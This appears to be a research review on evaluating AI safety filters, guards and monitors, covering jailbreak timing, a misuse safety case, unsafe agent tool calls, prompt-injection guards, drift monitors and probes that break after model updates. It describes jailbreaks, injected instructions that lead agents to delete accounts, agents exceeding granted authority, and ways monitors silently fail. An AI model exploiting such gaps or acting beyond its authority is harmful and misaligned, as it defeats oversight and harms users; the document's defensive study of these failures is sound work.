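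The first row is the source of the institute's widely quoted 40-fold increase. It compares two particular systems, so it doesn't mean that filters in general became 40 times stronger in six months. The experts also broke the first system with a publicly known attack but had to invent one for the second. In the smartcard evaluators' terms, the 10 minutes are mostly the time needed to repeat an attack, and the seven hours are mostly the time needed to find one. If somebody published the second attack, others might apply it in minutes too.

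The third row matters most for stating a claim. The same model took about 30 times as long to jailbreak for biological misuse as for other harms, because developers put extra classifiers and effort into guarding against a few kinds of harm. If a developer reports that a jailbreak took five hours but doesn't name the harm, readers may assume the model is equally protected against others, such as fraud.

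Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". One reason is that attack time depends partly on luck, so a single timing can't show whether the filter was strong or the tester was unlucky. If the chance of finding a jailbreak were the same in every minute and the average search took five hours, about one search in 20 would end within 15 minutes, and about one in 20 would last more than 15 hours.

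The institute expects novices to take far longer than its experts. It also warns that a rule-breaking answer may be inaccurate or useless to a novice, so a short attack time doesn't necessarily mean a high risk of harm. Estimating risk from hours of effort requires further assumptions about who attacks and what they can do with the answers.

### From hours to risk: an example safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant, building on the UK institute's evaluation template. It describes an attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way.

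The developer has experts write a representative set of the requests an attacker would make, and red team members try to get them answered. For each member, the developer draws an evasion-cost curve, which shows how many requests the member has gotten answered after a given time spent evading safeguards. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an unprotected model's answer.

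Banning the red team's accounts would interrupt this test, so the developer leaves them active. It tells members when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to replace it. A second team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks. This team can't use illegal methods such as stolen identities, so experts have to estimate how much easier those methods would make getting past the checks.

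An "uplift model" then converts the curves into expected harm. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from each success, f(t) the distribution of the time novices are willing to invest, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R without the assistant and with the protected assistant, and the difference is the uplift. To get the success curve for the protected assistant, the developer delays the curve for the unprotected one. If a novice makes Q useful requests per day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes a total of E(r) days, then

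p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The novice reaches the same point as before, but E(r) days later. Suppose that Q is 2 and each request takes half a day of evasion. After 100 days a novice has fulfilled 100 requests, which would have taken 50 days without safeguards. With invented chances of success, the three situations might look like this:

| Time invested | Share of novices | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
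|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 75% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 days | 25% | 2% | 10% | 3% |

With 20 attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $10 million a year with no assistant, $65 million with an unprotected assistant and $15 million with a protected one. The safeguards therefore cut the assistant's uplift from $55 million to $5 million a year. The uplift is more useful for making a decision than a number of red-team hours, because the developer can compare it with a limit set in advance. But if a published jailbreak reduced the evasion time to almost nothing, the uplift would return to $55 million.

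### Testing the premises

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can choose cautious values. The model's results depend largely on three premises.

One assumption behind a safety case that considers only people with less than $30,000 is that the assistant can raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices. Whether this is true depends on the model, and it may stop being true as models improve. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". For such a model, the safety case would leave out some of the most dangerous attackers.

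Another premise is that red-team members are, on average, more competent than individual novices, as well as properly paid and equipped. But when attackers can share what they find, their number matters as well as their average skill. Suppose a developer hires 20 experts, each with a 10 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak. There is a 12 percent chance that all of them fail. If 10,000 hobbyists each have a 0.1 percent chance, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and a novice can copy the result from the internet. Experts from outside Anthropic's programme broke its two-stage system, which also shows that a well-paid red team can miss attacks that other people find.

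To address copying, the proposal has the red team keep working after release. The team searches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, and can spend up to what a novice could to buy them. The developer also offers bounties and retrains its filters every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found. These measures work only on jailbreaks that somebody reports, posts or sells openly enough for the developer to notice. Anthropic's top bounty of $35,000 is more than a single novice could pay, but a seller could sell the same jailbreak to several novices.

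The third premise is that the developer will correct the problem within one month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit, if necessary by restricting access to the assistant. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary. They tested it in a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made all safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit because novices needed time to carry out their plans.

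However, the three months start when the jailbreak appears, while the one month starts when the developer identifies the rising risk. A developer who took more than two months to notice a privately traded jailbreak would be too late. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, although news of one could attract people who otherwise wouldn't have tried.

A month is also far too long for harms that take only a few days or a handful of answers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such cases as an open problem. Their method suits slow projects that need many answers, and only where the developer can still withdraw access, so it can't work in this form for a model whose weights are already public.

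## Tools and agents

An agent consists of a language model that can call tools, such as a program that searches a database or sends email, and a harness, the software and standing instructions that connect the model to those tools. An attacker who gets past a chatbot's filter obtains text, whereas an agent can do harm directly by sending money, deleting files or passing on private data.

"Agent" can mean anything from a model with one tool to a system that plans and remembers over hundreds of steps, so a claim about a filter needs to describe the agent setup it holds for. The last column of the table describes an invented email assistant.

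| Part of the context | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Every tool available in the test, and the harness | Search mail, open attachments, send mail |
| Permissions | What each tool can reach, and which calls need approval | One user's mailbox, with approval for mail to new addresses |
| Untrusted text | Where other people's text can enter | Incoming mail and attachments |
| Steps | The most tool calls tested, and what happens after a block | 20 calls, after which the task stops |
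| Reversibility | Which actions nobody can undo | Deleted mail stays for 30 days, but sent mail is gone |

### The same request as text and as an action

Suppose a bank employee asks a chatbot how to raise a customer's transfer limit. The chatbot explains a few steps from the staff manual, which harms nobody. If the employee instead gives the task to an agent connected to the bank's systems, the agent may raise the limit without the required approval, and a thief could then empty the account. The harm depends on whose account it is, who approved the change and whether the bank can reverse a transfer, and a filter can't find any of this in the wording of the request. A chat user also has time to reconsider before following advice, while an agent may act within seconds.

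### Whether refusals carry over

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether models that refuse a request in chat also avoid acting on it. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, an ordinary prompt with tools available, and a prompt with tools that pressed the model to comply. They gave the resulting 384 harmful requests to five open-weight models. They used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected health data or left out a required approval.

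| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal, ordinary prompt | Unsafe call after a chat refusal, under pressure | Unsafe call, all harmful requests, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 17% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 11% |

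The highest figure, 66 percent, is for Qwen3-14B under pressure, and it is a share of the roughly 289 requests that the model had refused in chat. About 190 of these led to an unsafe call, which is 49 percent of all 384 harmful requests. For this model, a refusal in chat was a poor guide to its actions. With ordinary prompts, it made unsafe calls for 52 percent of the requests it had refused in chat and, by the study's totals, for about 62 percent of the rest.

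Low figures need checking too. Command R7B called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools for only 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama, so its low rate on harmful requests partly reflects how rarely it called tools in general.

Compared with neutral instructions, safety reminders in the harness's instructions cut the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma and from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen.

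These results don't isolate the effect of tools, because the wording of the prompts also changed. The tool prompts named particular tools to use, while the chat prompts never mentioned tools. In addition, the models only wrote the tool calls, and no system ran them.

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) controlled for wording more closely in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. They gave 11 image-reading models harmful questions about pictures, such as how to pick the pocket of the person shown. The models answered with and without tools for zooming, tagging objects, reading text and running code. These tools only examined the picture, so any harm was still in the written answer.

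Across three benchmarks, the models failed to refuse 32.3 percent of requests without tools and 38.0 percent with them, a rise of 5.7 points. The rise ranged from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. These percentages are shares of all harmful requests, so the 5.7-point rise is not comparable with Gupta and colleagues' 66 percent. The net rise equals about 8 percent of the requests that the models refused without tools.

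On five of the models, tools raised failures by about four points whether the prompts were short or structured. Models failed to refuse about as often with a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture as with the real one (34.2 and 34.0 percent), so the act of calling a tool seems to matter more than what the tool returns. The effect was larger in a commercial product, Gemini 3 Flash, which failed to refuse 33.1 percent of the requests in its normal mode and 48.2 percent in its built-in agentic vision mode.

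Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool results bury the harmful request under other material. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls rose, but part of that pattern is automatic because a model that refuses at once makes no calls. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced failures in every model, which is better evidence for their explanation.

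### One model in five science agents

An agent's harness can affect its safety more than the model does. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put four GPT models into five existing agents for chemistry and biology. They made 50 requests for ways to make a compound more harmful, and compared each agent with the same model on its own. The table shows the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, for three of the models.

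| Agent | GPT-5.2, direct request | GPT-5.2, reworded request | GPT-5.5, adaptive attack | GPT-6 Luna, direct request | GPT-6 Luna, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | −14 | +58 | −2 | +22 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +16 | +58 | 0 | +24 |
| Biomni | +22 | +20 | +54 | 0 | +26 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | +52 | −2 | +28 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +42 | +36 | 0 | +6 |

GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to one of the 50 direct requests on its own and to 36 inside DrugAgent. When the requests were reworded, it gave harmful answers to 21 more requests in DrugAgent than on its own, and to seven fewer in CACTUS. Both tests counted a request if at least one of three tries produced a harmful answer, so the rate per attempt would be lower.

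The fall in CACTUS could come from technical errors as well as from more refusals, because either can stop an agent from producing a harmful answer. Lee and colleagues warn that such errors are unlikely to protect anyone for long as models improve. The researchers do not know which parts of the harnesses caused the changes.

For the newest model, GPT-6 Luna, the success rate of direct requests stayed low in all five agents. An adaptive attack, which revises each request based on the model's previous answers, succeeded on 2 percent of requests against the model alone and on 8 to 30 percent against the agents. A developer who tested only direct requests would wrongly conclude that the model is as safe in an agent as it is alone.

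### Chat guards and agent guards

A guard model can check an agent by reading its action record, which lists the user's request, the tool calls and their results. It can check the whole record after the agent finishes or check each step before the agent takes it.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three guards made for chat with five made for agents, including its own. When a user's harmful request caused the unsafe steps, the chat guards had F1 scores of 77 to 82 percent, higher than any of the agent guards. When instructions hidden in a tool's results caused them, the chat guards scored 0 to 26 percent and the agent guards 56 to 93 percent. Chat guards therefore work well for agents when the harm is visible in the request, as it would be in a chat.

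Both sets of steps come from a benchmark that Mou, Xue and colleagues built to train and test a guard called TS-Guard (*ToolSafe*, 2026). The harmful requests come from the AgentHarm benchmark, and the injected instructions come from AgentDojo, in which users give harmless tasks. The table's shares of safe steps flagged are calculated from the accuracy and catch rates reported in *ToolSafe*.

| Guard | Made for | Harmful requests: unsafe steps caught | Harmful requests: safe steps flagged | Injections: unsafe steps caught | Injections: safe steps flagged |
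|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Chat | 81% | 18% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Chat | 85% | 31% | 2% | 1% |
| ShieldAgent | Agents | 96% | 91% | 97% | 54% |
| Safiron | Agents | 32% | 17% | 56% | 23% |
| TS-Guard | Agents | 97% | 46% | 89% | 7% |

Qwen3Guard caught only six of the 352 unsafe steps caused by injections, yet its accuracy on these records was 71 percent. A guard that passed every step would have had the same accuracy, because 868 of the 1,220 steps were safe. ShieldAgent caught nearly all the unsafe steps but also flagged more than half of the safe ones, so an agent under its control would finish few tasks.

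The scores also depend on how the test treats borderline steps, which make up 43 percent of the AgentHarm records. The table counts them as unsafe. When Mou and colleagues counted them as safe, TS-Guard's F1 on these records fell from 90 to 56 percent, below the 64 percent scored by GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

To check whether test tasks had leaked into TS-Guard's training data, Mou and colleagues also measured how similar the test tasks were to the training tasks. They embedded each task's instruction and tool descriptions, then found the closest training task for each test task. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity to the nearer of two training sets was 0.75 for AgentDojo and 0.78 for AgentHarm, and no test task reached 0.9.

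A developer could publish the same measure as part of an operating envelope. If a customer's tasks averaged only 0.5, the test results would be weak evidence of how well the filter would perform on them. Closeness would not guarantee good performance, though. Tasks from a third benchmark, ASB, also scored 0.78, and TS-Guard's F1 was 95 percent on those and 90 percent on AgentHarm.

Guards can remain accurate on sources of risk that were not in their training data. Zheng and colleagues trained a version of StepGuard on two of eight sources, such as malicious users and injected instructions. Its accuracy on the other six was 75 percent, close to the 77 percent of a version trained on all eight.

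A filter's effect on a working agent also depends on what happens after it blocks a step. Mou and colleagues tested TS-Guard with an agent based on GPT-4o. In one set-up, a block ended the task. In the other, the agent received the guard's explanation and could try something else. Attacks in AgentDojo succeeded about 1 percent of the time in both, but the agent completed 21 percent of its harmless tasks in the first set-up and 43 percent in the second. The first set-up also had an extra input filter, which may account for some of the gap. The guard's miss rate on single steps would be the same in both set-ups.

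### Harmless instructions carried out unsafely

Agents can also do damage when the user means well and nobody is attacking. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) studies this in computer use, where an agent clicks and types on a desktop. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the agent should leave the other history in the browser alone.

Guards labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The best guard, a prompted version of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right 79.9 percent of the time. It was right about all 49 actions from ordinary runs, but people had labelled them all as allowed, so this shows only that it didn't block any. It was right about half of the 58 actions from tasks with an added risk, such as the extra browser history.

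Another guard, DeAction, was 84 percent accurate on the benchmark its developers published with it but 58 percent accurate on OSGuard, using the same underlying model. It caught only 21 percent of the unsafe actions in OSGuard. The two accuracy figures are not fully comparable, because DeAction's benchmark has two labels and OSGuard has three.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also ran an agent on 45 complete tasks. Without a guard, the agent finished all of them, 17 unsafely. With the best guard, it finished 28 safely and 15 unsafely. The guard stopped the other two, one of which the agent had finished safely without it. A difference of two unsafe tasks could easily be chance, so a guard that classifies four in five actions correctly may add almost no protection over a whole task.

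### Scope and authority

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that refusal is the wrong unit for judging agents, and the YouTube example fits this argument. Let A be the authority that the user granted and auth(a) the authority that an action a uses. The action goes too far when auth(a) is not contained in A. Deleting the whole history goes beyond A, while deleting only the YouTube entries stays within it. The agent complies in both cases, so a test that records only refusal and compliance scores them the same.

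Li and Zhao propose three separate checks:

safe(a) = C(a) ∧ R(a) ∧ B(a)

C means that the action does what the user wanted, R means that it stays within the granted authority, and B means that no attacker controls it. All three must hold. An agent that refuses a harmless task fails on C, and one that deletes more than it was authorized to fails on R.

In one cited experiment, a model trained to reject injected instructions did worse than the untrained original. The injected text asked the agent to delete a user's account as part of a supposed test and contained none of the usual warning words. The original model refused, while the trained one carried out such attacks 78 percent of the time. In another cited study, which involved no attacker, models often chose a tool with broad access when a narrow one would do, because the broad tool needed fewer details.

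Gupta and colleagues' measurements inside their five models support the same conclusion. They found an internal signal associated with refusal, which was weaker in four of the models when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 90 percent of unsafe tool calls in Gemma and between 13 and 34 percent in the other four models, mostly because the model then made no call. At least 80 percent of the calls the models still made were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model makes a call much more than whether the call is safe.

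Li and Zhao's conclusion that training cannot make actions safe goes too far. They argue that the text the model reads doesn't show what authority was granted or where an instruction came from. That information is missing from the action itself, but a model or guard often receives part of it in the user's request and the record of earlier steps. StepGuard reads both, along with the tools' descriptions and the proposed call, and had an F1 of 93 percent on injected instructions. Safety reminders also reduced unsafe calls in every model that Gupta and colleagues tested.

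An agent should still refuse a user who has full authority but wants to do harm. For example, it should not buy bomb materials for a customer, even with the customer's own money. For other requests, the most common failure is an action that exceeds its permitted scope. A refusal rate doesn't measure this, so developers should report how often it happens.

Li and Zhao would enforce that scope with a program outside the model that checks each call against the user's permissions. They acknowledge that specifying those permissions for open-ended tasks is an unsolved problem. In the YouTube task, ordinary browser permissions would allow the agent to delete everything.

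### What fixed rules can enforce

Ordinary code can enforce many of the requirements that an organisation can write down precisely. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that must not cancel a flight the customer has already taken. The model may break this rule if it is only in the prompt, but a cancellation tool that first checks the flight's status will reject the call, whatever led the agent to make it.

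A rule like this supports a worst-case claim. The claim holds in every language and medium and against any attacker budget, as long as the check has no errors and the agent has no other way to cancel a flight.

Hong and colleagues examined the requirements for three narrow-purpose agents, for customer service, in-car assistance and medical records. They judged that fixed rules could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74 percent. Of these, 88 needed only simple checks, such as validating a call's details or asking the user to confirm. The 126 exclude statements that were not requirements for the agent's behaviour. A language model wrote the requirements for medical records, and rules could enforce 60 percent of those, compared with 86 percent for the other two agents together. These figures don't measure how much harm the rules would prevent, since one unenforceable requirement could matter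 more than ten enforceable ones.

Four kinds of requirement resisted fixed rules:

- Style, such as a medical assistant keeping a neutral tone.
- Not making things up.
- Following a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip's.
- Common-sense judgement, such as whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation.

Developers can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder one that code can check. For example, a rule could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but this would also block it for customers who asked for their money back in other words.

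In Hong and colleagues' experiments, agents given the enforceable requirements only in their prompts broke them in 20 to 78 percent of tasks. Fixed rules eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. One likely reason is that a blocked call returns a clear error, and the agent can then try a permitted action.

The method suits agents with few tools and a known job. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 85 percent contain no requirement precise enough to verify. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had a verifiable set of rules that applied across tasks. A developer whose agent can browse the web and run any program would have to rely on guards and refusals for much of the risk.

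### What the joint agentic test found about testing

The national institutes behind the joint language test also tested agents, mainly to find problems with the testing methods. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private data, in English and eight other languages. One model passed 46 percent of the tasks and the other 23 percent, averaged across the languages.

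The rest of the tasks include more than safety failures. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't work the tools, and the pass rate's denominator includes tasks that annotators could not judge because of technical errors. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks failed in execution. An agent that can't use its tools well enough to commit fraud today may be able to after an upgrade, so developers should count technical failures separately.

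Some of these failures came from the test itself. The tools were simulated, and one simulated code-hosting site didn't accept the real site's search syntax. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which broke the tool. Some agents recognised that they were in a simulation. One generated a false identity for a government application while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly, and it might have behaved differently with a real form.

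Annotators disagreed about what counted as safe, for example whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Verdicts from two models used as judges differed from people's verdicts on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and language. This often happened when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People marked this as a failure because the agent had already done part of the harm, while some judge models passed it because the agent had not finished. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating the full record of the agent's actions as well as the outcome.

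Each result comes from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks. The overall pass rate is also hard to interpret because safe behaviour differs between scenarios. An agent should refuse a malicious task, ask for details when a request is unclear, and ignore an injected instruction while finishing the user's work. If half of the tasks were malicious, an agent that refused everything would score 50 percent, higher than either model's average, despite failing every other task. Seah and colleagues therefore suggest a separate pass rate for each scenario.

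## Inputs outside the envelope and claims that expire

A driverless car that leaves the conditions it was designed for can pull over and stop. A text filter has no equally safe default, because refusing a request can fail an honest user and answering it can help a dishonest one. When an input falls outside the operating envelope, a developer can have the system refuse, send the case to a stronger check or a person, or answer without any claim about how well the filter works for that input.

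The design in *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) adds a limited answer, which might explain why a chemical is dangerous without telling the user how to make it. The system sends a case for internal review if it is too uncertain or if the two least risky actions are nearly tied. It refuses if nobody has authorised a review. Each action also has to keep the risk of catastrophic help below a ceiling, and the risk includes an allowance ε for distribution shift:

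risk = (1 − ε) × expected harm + ε × worst possible harm

Suppose a request has a 1 percent estimated chance of being harmful, answering a harmful request counts as a harm of 1, and the risk ceiling is 0.05. With no allowance for shift, the risk of answering is 0.01, so the system may answer. If the allowance, ε, is 0.05, the risk rises to 0.0595 and the system has to choose a safer action. The developer chooses ε but has little to base that choice on for an untested language. Eslamimehr's experiments compared models' answers and did not run these rules on live traffic.

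### Refusing untested languages and media

If a system refused every request in an untested language or medium, its published miss rate would apply to everything it answered. Attackers would have to use languages and media in which the developer has measured how often the filter fails. This is a strong reason to refuse untested inputs when the filter is meant to block help with weapons.

The objection to refusing untested inputs is that nearly all the people refused would be harmless. Suppose 10,000 requests arrive in an untested language and ten of them are harmful. Refusing them all blocks 9,990 harmless requests. If the filter would have caught eight of the harmful ones anyway, the refusals prevent only two misses. The refusals also affect people whose languages developers test last, and a rule against untested audio would exclude people who can't type.

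When a request arrives in an untested language, the system could refuse it only if it concerns the most severe harms. This would block fewer harmless requests, but the system would still have to recognise those subjects in that language. It could also translate the request and filter the translation. The developer would then have to test the translator and the filter together, since a mistranslation can hide the harm. Human reviewers could handle some cases, though not within seconds, and few companies have reviewers who read Luganda.

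Perhaps the best reply is that a language need not stay untested for long. If a filter blocks all 300 harmful prompts in an independently drawn sample from that language, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is about 1 percent. Until the developer has run such a test, refusing seems defensible where the risk is weapons, but where the risk is rude messages, it is probably better to answer without making a claim about the filter's miss rate.

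### Noticing a change without labels

A program can immediately recognise an unsupported file type, and usually an unsupported language. New topics and styles are harder to notice because nobody labels requests as harmful or harmless when they arrive, but a change in the filter's own scores may mean that the inputs have changed.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), a monitor looks for such changes in three steps:

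1. It records the first 100 or 200 scores as a reference and freezes them. If the reference kept updating, it would absorb a slow drift.
2. After each new input, it compares the same number of recent scores with the reference, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D = maxₛ |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|. Here F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 95 percent of the reference scores but only 60 percent of the recent ones are at or below 0.2, D is at least 0.35.
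3. It raises an alarm if D passes a threshold. To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts with no change, noted the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

The test streams contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of another kind, such as reworded harmful requests or known jailbreaks. Four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random seeds gave 800 runs. In 86.8 percent of them, the monitor raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. The other runs all had false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream, so the monitor never missed a change completely.

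With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 inputs after the change. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay ranged across classifiers and changes from 24 inputs for a small classifier called DeBERTa on known jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard 3 on prompts in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore.

The false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent when the harmless traffic included code, creative writing and longer conversations. Resetting the threshold on similar mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6 percent. A developer therefore has to calibrate a monitor on the kind of traffic it will receive.

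Leong cautions that the experiment tests whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not whether it detects lost accuracy. The prompts before the change were harmless and most of those after it were harmful, so even a filter that recognised every harmful prompt would set off the alarm. The monitor can also fail to raise an alarm when the filter is failing. When the new inputs were attacks that had already fooled DeBERTa, their scores looked like those of harmless prompts, and the monitor on DeBERTa missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

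Small changes are hard to detect too. In a simulation, the monitor raised an alarm 80 percent of the time only when about a fifth of the traffic had changed. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a change in 4 percent of the traffic, but took about 930 inputs to do so. Its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear, because one run gave nearly 100 percent and another about 7 percent. A new jailbreak in one request per thousand would be far below what either method detected.

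A second classifier can catch some attacks that score monitoring misses. A comparison of DeBERTa's scores with Llama Guard's flagged 37 of 49 attacks that DeBERTa had scored as safe. Leong suggests sending an input to a person if the filter passes it but the second classifier considers it harmful. If the drift alarm sounds while both classifiers rate the inputs harmful, people should label a sample of recent traffic. The study did not test whether these suggestions for sorting cases reduce harm.

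### Conformal prediction after a shift

Conformal prediction gives a filter a principled way to abstain on uncertain cases. For each of a set of labelled examples, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability that the filter assigned to the correct label. The developer then sets a cutoff above about 90 percent of these values. For a new input, the system keeps every label whose value is within the cutoff.

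Suppose the cutoff is 0.4. If the filter gives "harmful" a probability of 0.7, the values are 0.3 for "harmful" and 0.7 for "harmless", so only "harmful" remains. If the filter gives "harmful" a probability of 0.55, the values are 0.45 and 0.55, so neither label remains and the system can send the case to a stronger check. A higher cutoff could leave both labels, which would also mean the filter was unsure.

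The correct label will be among those kept at least 90 percent of the time, provided that the new inputs and the labelled examples are exchangeable, which holds if they are independent draws from the same distribution. A distribution shift breaks this condition. A standard correction gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new traffic. The table shows how often the correct label was among those kept when Leong switched to reworded harmful prompts:

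| Classifier | Before the change | After the change | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

To calculate the weights, the system trained another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones by their embeddings. The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions and there were only a few hundred examples, so a classifier could separate almost any two groups. For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, it separated old inputs from new ones perfectly. Every old example therefore appeared to have no counterpart in the new traffic and received the same minimum weight, so the weighting corrected almost nothing.

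Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised the figure on known jailbreaks from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. The study did not measure whether compression helped with the other kinds of change.

Its labelled examples were also all harmless, while the new inputs all counted as harmful. Reweighting harmless examples can't show how a filter scores harmful ones, so the improvement may not carry over to other settings. Eslamimehr's rule, which suspends the guarantee when a shift is detected, is safer.

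### Filters that break after a model update

Some filters are probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers the main model computes as it processes a prompt. They take little compute to run, but an update to the main model can change those numbers while the probe stays the same.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, added noise to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier reads. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, but its average confidence fell only from 85 to 73 percent. It was more than 80 percent confident in 72 percent of its errors, so a developer who monitored only confidence could have missed the failure.

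The researchers describe the noise as about 2 percent of the embedding's length. But their formula for random noise adds noise separately to each of roughly 900 dimensions, so the total comes to about 60 percent of the length. They also warn that real updates may change embeddings differently from random noise.

Tests on models that were actually changed gave less extreme results. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports 2,520 tests of frozen probes on two models. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in only 2 percent of tests after quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, but in 43 to 54 percent after fine-tuning, depending on the method. Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning and making quick checks after quantization.

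Because AUC measures only ranking, it can stay almost the same when an update shifts every score and changes the error rates. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in 18 comparisons between publicly released models. They set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts before the update and left it unchanged afterwards.

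The false-block rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one, although AUC never changed by more than 0.006. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. When one Mistral chat model replaced another, the false-block rate fell and users would have noticed fewer refusals. But the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 73.8 to 36.5 percent, so the miss rate more than doubled.

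Many of the comparisons replaced a base model with its chat version, which is a larger change than most routine updates. In two of the eight comparisons where both models already had chat training, the false-block rate doubled or halved.

A developer can detect many changes in the false-block rate without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and estimating how many scores pass the threshold. In one set of comparisons, this check flagged 92 percent of the cases in which the false-block rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90 percent of the others. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores cleared only 54 percent of the others, because it reacts to any change in the scores.

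Recalculating the threshold from the stored prompts brought the false-block rate back to its target. But the developer has to protect those prompts, because an attacker who replaced 1 percent of them with chosen harmful prompts could raise the threshold so far that the probe caught fewer than 2 percent of harmful prompts. The developer also needs labelled harmful prompts to measure the new miss rate.

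### Monitors that return nothing

A reasoning model used as a safety monitor can fail without any change in its inputs or weights. Leong asked three older reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate 100 prompts, with a limit of 16 tokens per response. None returned a valid score, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. With 500 tokens, at least 99 percent of the scores were valid, and they separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly.

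The danger depends on how the surrounding program treats an empty response. In an early part of the study, the program counted it as "unsafe", so some models seemed to flag everything. A program that counted it as "safe" would let every attack through.

Testing a filter only on harmless prompts can hide failures that occur under a token limit. At a limit of 80 tokens, the study's fitted curve implies that o3 would return a valid score for more than 99 percent of simple harmless prompts, but it returned one for only 13 percent of harmful prompts with an attack string attached. A developer should count empty responses as failures and state the token limit as one of the test conditions.

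### Predicting a guard's mistakes

Privacy rules may prevent a developer from having people label live traffic. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether another model could predict a guard's mistakes in that situation. The predictor receives an input and the guard's verdict, and estimates whether the verdict is right. The researchers developed it on 12 labelled datasets and tested it on a thirteenth, repeating this until each of the 13 had been the test set.

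Granite Guardian's verdicts were right 58 percent of the time on average. A predictor based on GPT-5.4 was 84 percent accurate at predicting whether a verdict was right, a gain of about 25 points over assuming every verdict was right. The largest gains for two stronger guards were 11 and 14 points. On some datasets, the predictor did not help.

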